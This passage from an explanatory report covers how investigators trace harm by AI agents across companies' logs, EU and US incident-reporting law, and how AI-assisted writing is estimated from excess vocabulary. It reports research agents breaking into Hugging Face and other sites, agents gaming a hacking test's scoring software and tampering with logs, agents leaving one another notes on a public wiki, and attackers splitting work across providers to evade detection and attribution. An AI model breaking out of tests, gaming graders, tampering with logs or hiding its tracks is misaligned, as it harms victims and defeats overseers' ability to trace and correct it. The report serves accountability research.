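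A provider that searched only its customers' accounts would still have found nothing, because the sessions belonged to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face also could not rule out that the attacker was running an open-weight model on its own machines, which the method can't trace because no provider sees the calls. A company that received no match from any provider would not know whether the model was self-hosted, the marker had been lost on the way, or a provider had searched badly.

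The marker also has to reach the agent. This is easy when the agent answers messages, but if it chooses its own targets, the authorities have to guess where it will go next and intercept it there. A wrong guess wastes the marker but doesn't implicate anyone. The researchers also assume that providers search honestly, which is a large assumption because a match would show that a provider's own test had caused the harm.

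### Who is able to join the records

Australia's industry department commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* from Gradient Institute, a research organisation. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort systems of interacting agents into tiers by the least amount of shared governance that the agents' owners can rely on:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
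- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can control the whole.
- In open environments, agents work across public infrastructure with no central authority.

In the higher tiers, no single organisation can take the measures that would reduce a risk. The message board inside OpenAI was under singular governance, since OpenAI owned all 1,200 agents and all their logs. When the agents reached Hugging Face, they were in an open environment, and no agreement covered what either company should record or whom it should ask.

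Joined audit records look most practical in the federated tier, because members can make them a condition of entry. Each company's log would then contain enough shared information for an investigator to trace an event from one company's records to the next. Ordinary logs often lack this information, even when an investigator can read all of them.

Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, tested how much the missing links matter using 975 pairs of simulated business tasks. In each task, several agents worked together using one of three communication protocols. In one task of each pair, a participant misused its ordinary role. For example, it might advertise a service misleadingly, so that the agent coordinating a payment asked it whether the payment had been approved. If a later agent trusted the answer, the payment could go ahead.

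After a harmful run, a language model had to name the agent responsible, once with the protocol's standard records and once with added records that linked which agent was chosen, what it delivered, who relied on it and what changed as a result. The F1 score combines the share of named agents that were responsible with the share of responsible agents that were named. It is 100 per cent when the answer is exactly right and zero when no responsible agent is named.

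| Protocol | Standard records | With cross-agent records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANP, an open network with no central coordinator | 0% | 93.9% |
| A2A, in which agents deal directly with one another | 20.0% | 100% |
| BCS, with a central coordinator | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP's score was zero for all five kinds of misuse, and rose to between 83.3 and 100 per cent with the added records. Its standard records included each agent's identity and whether each call succeeded, but did not connect an answer to the agent that later acted on it. BCS did much better because its coordinator already recorded who belonged to each session and where messages went. This fits Reid and colleagues' tiers, since the standard records were poorest where nobody was in charge.

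The high scores probably overstate what real companies could achieve. The experimenters ran every agent and held every record, so no company had withheld or deleted its log. They also ruled out participants working together and designed the added records for these tasks. A real investigator might not know that a harmful run had happened.

### Deleted logs, private logs and rivals

A log search fails if the provider has deleted the log. If a provider kept customers' sessions for 30 days, a search after 11 days, as in the Hugging Face case, would have worked, but the logs of breaches that went undiscovered from April to July would have been gone. Anthropic and OpenAI could look back months because the sessions came from their own test runs. Providers often promise to delete customers' sessions early, and some of Anthropic's contracts rule out storing them. Searching for markers based on meaning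 may be harder still, because Chocron and colleagues propose keeping the data needed for that search only in a short-lived store.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, consider an adversary who waits until the logs have been deleted. They suggest keeping proof of a record for longer than the record itself. The proof is a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry also has a number, so a missing number shows that an entry was removed or lost. A provider could then delete a conversation on schedule and still prove later that a surviving copy, perhaps in a victim's files, is genuine. But nobody can use the fingerprint to search for a caller's mood or a half-remembered phrase.

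*HANSARD* is an untested design that assumes the suspects in an incident also produce the records of it. That is a real concern after July, when agents tried to tamper with logs. The design therefore requires evidence from more than one party before an investigator names who was responsible. The credentials that linked OpenAI to Hugging Face met that standard because each company had found them independently.

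Confidentiality makes such cooperation difficult for both sides. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases of AI incidents rarely include an agent's reasoning or browsing history, because companies submit reports voluntarily and these records can be sensitive. They want developers to keep activity logs and information about the tools an agent used, and to give these records to investigators on request without publishing them.

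Victims also have data they want to keep private. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and noted as a benefit that this analysis sent no attack data or credentials to an outside provider.

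METR's visit to OpenAI is one working compromise, in which outsiders read the records on the company's premises and publish their findings. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants deeper investigations into whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that these could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts.

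Competition also discourages providers from helping. A provider that finds a match has evidence against itself or a paying customer. When OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police report. A rival that kept its logs for only a week could truthfully answer that it had found nothing, and could advertise the short retention to customers as a privacy feature. If the victim is an AI company, asking every provider for help also means telling its competitors about a break-in. Having one neutral body send all the requests would avoid this, but providers would still have an incentive to delete logs early. Removing that incentive probably requires a minimum retention period for all providers.

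### Misuse divided among several providers' models

One operator can also use models from more than one provider. Chocron and colleagues cite a person who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Each provider's logs would have shown only part of the work, and some requests that look alarming next to the others can look routine alone.

Splitting the work also weakens a marker search. Suppose the authorities plant five markers on a website and providers report any session that contains at least four. If the operator sends some pages to one provider's model and the rest to another's, the first might receive three markers and the second two, so neither would report a match. Lowering the threshold to two would catch both sessions, but also many more innocent ones. A better rule would have providers report partial matches to one trusted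 body, which, unlike either provider alone, could look for two incomplete sets that together contain all five markers.

Even with all the records, it may be hard to say which agent caused the harm. Suppose agents from two providers are each able to send stolen data out, and one of them does. Without that agent, the other would have done it, so removing either one changes nothing. Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone arranges this deliberately. They measure it by rerunning the recorded events with some agents removed. If v is the drop in the probability of harm when a given set of agents is removed, A is the whole group and a is any one agent in it, then

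ρ = (v(A) − Σ v(a)) / v(A)

where Σ adds up the drops from removing each agent separately. In the example, removing both agents prevents the harm, so v(A) is 1, while removing either alone gives 0, so ρ is 1 and the combination is responsible. If instead one agent finds a password and the other uses it, removing either one prevents the harm. Then ρ is (1 − 2)/1, or −1, and each agent was decisive.

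Such a rerun needs the exact version of each model and every response its tools returned. Each provider would have to keep its old versions and allow them to be rerun for an inquiry that might find the provider at fault.

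## Monitoring and incident reporting duties in EU and US law

OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government that OpenAI agents had got into a Medicare portal, and it sent the notice by email to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta (2026) describe the case in *AI Goes Off Script* and find no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report such an incident. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws.

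Most of these laws require a report only after an event has caused a listed harm, such as a death. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor the rise in German petrol margins began with such an event.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems include AI for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

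Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring. The provider must write a plan, then systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. No other duty in the Act comes as close to addressing harm from such interactions. But the provider judges when this analysis is relevant, and its data usually cover only its own side of the interaction.

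Article 73 deals with serious incidents. The Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

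DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The Act does not define how much harm to property counts as serious.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also meet a final deadline that depends on the harm. The table compares these deadlines with those in the voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models.

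| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law that protects individuals | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not on the list | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |

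The reporting deadline is counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and a patient dies on 1 March. On 3 March the hospital realises that the software may have delayed the treatment. The provider must report as soon as it suspects the link, and no later than 13 March. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

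The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A provider that rolls back a faulty version within hours would therefore be wise to keep a copy of that version. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. In principle, the Commission could then notice a pattern too weak to detect in any one country.

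### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

Most of these duties do not yet bind anyone in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to before December 2027.

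The amendment also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first companies need them. And it changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must pass the information to a national authority.

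The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), and took comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have issued a final version. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as partly an early warning system to help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns".

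The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and keep it secure. The provider must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. The Commission has published a reporting template for these providers and makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

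Under the EU AI Act, the duty to assess risk is much broader than the duty to report. Systemic risk includes serious negative effects on society as a whole that can spread widely because so many people and products use a model. If a model gave millions of people the same biased financial advice, the provider might have to assess that as a systemic risk before and after release, but would not have to report it as a serious incident until the advice had led to one of the harms the Act lists.

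The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the missing deadlines for reporting incidents. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day period.

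According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a signatory must also send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must look for incidents beyond its own logs, in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. These duties matter for cases like the German wiki, where an outsider noticed first.

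These deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report an incident it has noticed, but not how long it takes to notice one. Whether the reporting duties ever apply therefore depends largely on the monitoring duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

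- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A test designed to bring out such behaviour does not count.

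The developer must report an incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can send reports to the Office too. Starting in 2027, the Office will publish an anonymized, aggregate summary each year, but the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

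The definition of catastrophic risk covers only the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, "arising from a single incident", such as a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If ten million people each lost 100 dollars a year through a model's bad advice, the total would be a billion dollars a year, but no single incident would have caused it.

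New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours and use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. The shorter deadline does not cover incidents outside that definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout by an AI agent so far has clearly met it.

The fourth kind of incident on California's list most closely matches the events of 2026. During the July hacking test, some of OpenAI's agents tried to trick the scoring software and tamper with logs. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests of deception didn't apply. The developer would still have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, a judgement its own staff make first.

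### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about break-ins by their AI agents before announcing them publicly, according to *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, a Financial Express article that relays Reuters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026 and announced it the next day, so it notified the Commission well within the Code's five-day deadline.

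Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report at all. The Act's list of harms doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, and nobody died or lost an essential service. Most of the activity also came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act contains exemptions for research. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

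The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and Commission guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. A victim's costs might also amount to serious harm to property, but the Act sets no monetary threshold for this.

In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the definition arguably would not cover the attack, so careful readers disagree about what the definition covers. If the duty depends mainly on the Code, a company that hasn't signed it could have a much weaker duty to report a similar breach. The same is true of a company whose agents break in but do no measurable damage.

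### The wiki and RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

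A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it had reported only the gravest case. If OpenAI's account is right, the case caused none of the harms on the Act's list, so there was nothing to report. The researchers say there was an attempted attack, but the list doesn't clearly include attempts either.

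What OpenAI did about the wiki is less clear. Some press accounts say it sent the Commission an incident report, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not reported the case. Both could be true if OpenAI told the AI Office about the episode without formally filing it as a serious incident. Hennis (2026) placed the wiki below the Act's threshold in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a post for a training company. A day later, Hennis (2026) described a report that OpenAI may not have been required to file, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

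When only lawyers can apply a definition, and they disagree about it, a company can safely report either everything that might count or only what it would be embarrassing to hide. OpenAI's public record up to September looks more like the second approach, although it had promptly told the Commission about the worst case.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a provider of general-purpose models that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. If the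 answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

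On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed reports but that her staff still had no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her explanation that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

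Accounts of what came next differ. Euronews reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In December a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent information requests and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. They said the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission may favor this approach partly because the case would not depend on whether each break-in was a serious incident.

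### Harm without an event, a victim or a culprit

The laws work best for an accident, in which one system harms identifiable people on a known date. They also cover some slower effects, as the table shows for four cases. The table applies the EU definition whether or not a duty to report is in force yet.

| Effect | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
| --- | --- | --- |
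| A hiring tool ranks women slightly lower in several countries | Yes, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| A chatbot flatters people into bad decisions | Only if the provider can link it to a death or another listed harm | Very unlikely, because nobody has lost control of the model |
| Margins rise where both petrol stations in a market use pricing software | Very unlikely, because each driver loses little and the pricing may be legal | No, because the software is not a frontier model |
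| Agents leave one another notes on a public wiki | Probably not | Probably not, unless the deception shows a higher catastrophic risk |

The EU rules would catch the diffuse effect in the hiring tool example. No single rejection proves anything, but a provider that monitored results across all its customers could find the gap in results, and that finding would be enough to require a report. The gap might count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days. This category covers unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states, so it usually excludes tacit collusion, which is legal in most countries.

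Petrol pricing is also not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not apply to it however broadly the Commission interpreted "serious incident". Even if Article 73 did apply, neither vendor could have established the causal link using only its own customer's records.

Flattery raises the different problem of judging a causal link from statistical evidence. OpenAI has put the number of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 560,000. If an update raised that number by a quarter, to 700,000, and an A/B test proved it, OpenAI could be almost certain that the update had affected 140,000 people. But the chance that the update was responsible for any one person's signs would be 140,000 out of 700,000, or one in five.

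It is unclear whether a one-in-five chance that the update caused a patient's illness amounts to a reasonable likelihood. The update almost certainly harmed many people in the group, but it probably did not cause any particular patient's illness, so someone who assesses each case separately would find no incident to report. The Act's definition refers to "a person" and "an incident", which favours assessing cases separately, but it also includes harm that a system causes indirectly. The final guidance could settle the question with one worked example.

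The second reading has a perverse result. If an update quadrupled the number of cases, the update would probably have caused any given case, and the company would have to report. If an update to a service ten times larger raised the number by a quarter, it would harm nearly as many people, but the company would not have to report.

### The case for wider triggers

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, 2026) argue that the draft guidance wrongly assumes each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. Their examples include the German petrol stations and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and US shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into small tasks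 that each looked innocent to Claude. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over many occurrences.

Their examples are stronger than their remedy, because guidance on Article 73 cannot extend it to petrol stations, which the Act does not treat as high-risk, and Claude's part in the cyberattack would fall mainly under Article 55. The word "indirectly" in the definition of a serious incident may also let the Commission go further than they suggest. Wider guidance would help most with high-risk systems that interact, such as software from several vendors that balances the same electricity grid.

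A regulator is also better placed than a company to combine partial records from different vendors. If two vendors each reported an unexplained change below the threshold for a serious incident, the AI Office could notice that both changes began in the same markets in the same month. When Virkkunen complained that she lacked an overall picture, the companies had already reported what they believed they had to.

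Outsiders found the wiki messages and revealed the RubyGems activity, so it matters how outsiders can report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to do so. Since November 2025, people who work with AI providers have been able to report anonymously to the Commission through a whistleblower tool, and by August 2026 the Commission also had a complaints tool for everyone else. But Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, and complainants must give their names. Only companies that build on someone else's model have a separate route for complaints about those duties. The moderator of the German wiki would therefore have had no formal way to complain that OpenAI had breached Article 55.

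### The case against

The strongest objection is the number of reports. If companies had to report every conversation that might show harm, OpenAI's estimate alone would produce about 560,000 reports. Even if only one in a thousand were serious enough to file, and that many arrived each week, the AI Office would need 112 people to read the 560 weekly reports at one working day each. It added 38 staff in the summer of 2026 for all its enforcement work. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover also gives companies a reason to file doubtful cases, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

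Reporting also costs money, and the cost falls hardest on smaller firms, which is partly why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Reports may also contain users' conversations, trade secrets or details of a security hole that is still open, so a regulator that collected all of them would be a target for attackers. California's aggregate summaries protect this information, but a yearly summary is of little use to a victim trying to find out whose agent has broken in.

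A wide reporting duty might also discourage companies from studying their systems' effects. Anthropic measured how often Claude's conversations could distort users' beliefs and published the result, though no law required it to. If every such finding had to be reported within 15 days and exposed the company to a fine, its lawyers might have advised against the study. Narrow duties carry this risk too, since a company that never examines its agents' logs will find no serious incidents in them.

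### Reporting trends instead of incidents

Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers decide in advance how they will measure such a rise. The AI Act has no equivalent, although its definition of a serious incident borrows heavily from product safety law.

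The test of statistical significance would need changing for chatbots, because its result depends on how many replies a company samples, and a company could avoid the duty by sampling fewer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the observed rate of harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4 cases per 100,000 replies. Samples of 200,000 replies from each model would contain about 112 and 127 cases, a gap that chance could easily produce. On a service with 100 million replies a day, with one full day of replies from each model, the same gap would be more than 20 standard errors from zero.

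A rule could instead set a fixed sample size and require a report when a rate rises by half or more. With 200,000 replies from each model, cases of emotional reliance would have risen from about 25 to about 64 between the same two models, an increase that chance would almost never produce. Hateful content, calculator hacking and lying about tools would also have crossed the threshold. OpenAI could have put all of these in one short report per release without including any user's conversations, and the AI Office could have compared the figures with those of other companies.

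The main drawback is that the report can cover only the behaviours on the list. A company whose list omitted flattery would not have reported a rise in it in April 2025. Regulators could require every provider to list certain behaviours, and outside researchers could propose others.

Trend reports from AI providers would not have revealed the petrol stations' higher margins either, because no software vendor was tracking prices across the market. The higher margins came to light through Germany's public record of petrol prices. All stations had to report their prices, whether or not they used software and whether or not anyone had recognised an incident.

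## Estimating AI use from changes in published text

Outsiders can use published text much as economists used Germany's record of petrol prices. People don't have to report using a chatbot to write a scientific abstract or a complaint about a bank. But some words appear far more often in chatbot text than in human writing, so a large collection of texts changes measurably when many of the writers start using chatbots. Researchers can measure that change without a provider's logs, which Anthropic's Clio needs.

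### Counting words that appear too often

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compares how often words appeared with how often they would be expected to appear based on earlier years. Statisticians estimated the death toll of the Covid pandemic in the same way, by comparing all deaths with the expected number. The paper uses 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

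For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and in 2022 and projected the trend two years ahead. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it. If p is a word's share in a given year, the share they expected in 2024 is

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word appeared in 20 per cent of abstracts in 2021 and 21 per cent in 2022. The expected share for 2024 is 21 + 2 × 1 = 23 per cent. If the word appeared in 28 per cent, the gap is 5 percentage points. If a word had been declining, its expected share stays at the 2022 level, which makes the gap smaller than it would be if the decline were projected forward.

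The gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts written or edited with AI, provided that the projection is right. If AI had been used on only 4 per cent of abstracts, it could have raised the word's share by at most 4 points, even by adding the word to every one of them. A gap of 5 points therefore means that AI was used on at least 5 per cent. In the real data, the gap for "potential" was 5.2 points. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, but it is so rare that its gap gives only a low bound.

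Kobak and colleagues raised their lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a list of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate list of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "particularly". They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

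Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so the researchers checked how unusual this change was. Covid brought 190 excess words in 2021, almost all of them related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, almost all of them style words, and two-thirds of the style words were verbs. A new research topic would not explain why words like "underscores" became more common in every field.

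The bound varied from about 5 per cent for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia to 41 per cent for papers on computation from China. This difference may not mean that British authors use AI much less. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting odd words, and they suspect the true share is closer to the highest bounds.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

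Some abstracts that AI touched would have contained "potential" anyway, and the simple gap ignores them. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Let β be the share of texts that AI touched, h the share of purely human texts that contain the word, and m the share of AI-assisted texts that do. The observed share q is then a blend:

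q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (q − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, against an expected 33 per cent. The gap is 17 points, which gives a corrected lower bound of 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25 per cent.

If AI-assisted texts almost always contain at least one word from the list, m is close to 1 and the bound becomes an estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues tried lists of different lengths, discarded those that gave unstable results, and took the highest remaining bound. They applied this method to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and concluded that by December 2025 AI had been used in 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers.

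A paper counts towards the 89 per cent if AI was used in any part of it. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 per cent in discussion sections and 32 per cent in methods sections.

Estimates for the same year differ widely between methods. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kyle Siler, who compared the frequency of marker words per thousand words before and after 2022.

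| Method | Texts | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple gap (Kobak and colleagues) | PubMed abstracts | At least 13.5% | Not covered |
| Overlap of word rates (Siler) | Full papers from four publishers | 36% | 57% |
| Corrected bound (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Abstracts of open-access papers | 31% | 53% |
| Corrected bound (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Full open-access papers | 52% | 77% |

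Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated texts and estimated the true share to within 2 percentage points. But the simulation left human writing unchanged, so it could not test the most important assumption, that the 2018 to 2022 trend still describes how people would write in 2025 without AI.

When the words on the list are common, a small error in the share of papers expected to contain them without AI has a large effect on the estimate. In the researchers' comparison of countries, the chosen words appeared in 83 per cent of papers in 2022 and 95 per cent in 2025, and the researchers estimated AI use at 68 per cent. That implies an expected share of about 84 per cent. If people's own habits had raised it to 88 per cent, the estimate would fall to (0.95 − 0.88) ÷ (1 − 0.88), or 58 per cent. The researchers find it reassuring that surveys broadly agree with their estimates.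 In one from mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. But such surveys ask what people do in general, not whether they used AI on a particular paper.

### Solving for the blend

The second method starts with samples of human and AI writing. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied it to peer reviews, the reports that experts write on papers submitted to a conference. For the human sample, they used reviews written before ChatGPT was released. For the AI sample, they had a model write reviews from the papers and the conference's instructions to reviewers.

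They then measured how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each sample. From those rates they could calculate the probability of any sentence x under human writing, P(x), and under AI writing, Q(x), by multiplying the probabilities that each adjective is present or absent. If a share α of the sentences comes from AI, the probability of a sentence is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the α that maximises

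L(α) = Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

A single word is enough to estimate α. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 11 per cent of AI sentences, and that 200 of 10,000 new sentences, or 2 per cent, contain it. The most probable α is then 10 per cent, because 2 is a tenth of the way from 1 to 11. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Using many adjectives at once makes the estimate more precise.

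Liang and colleagues checked the method by mixing human and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true AI share, while the best detector that classified texts one at a time was off by up to 11.2 points.

### Why neither method works on one document

In the example above, 1,000 of the 10,000 sentences come from AI, and 110 of those contain the word. Of the 9,000 human sentences, 90 contain it. Someone who attributed every sentence containing the word to AI would be wrong 45 per cent of the time and would miss 890 of the 1,000 AI sentences. The estimated total of AI sentences is still accurate, because it is calculated from known rates without classifying individual sentences.

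The formula does not work for a single sentence. The expression (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x) is then a straight line in α, so the most probable α is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the word appears. A review of 20 sentences gives a slightly better estimate, but in the one-word example its standard error would still be about 31 percentage points. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) nevertheless uses this estimator to decide which individual reviews had AI help, and excludes any review that contains none of the listed words.

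The excess vocabulary method has the same weakness. Half of the abstracts from December 2025 contain the word "these", and about two-thirds of those would have contained it without AI.

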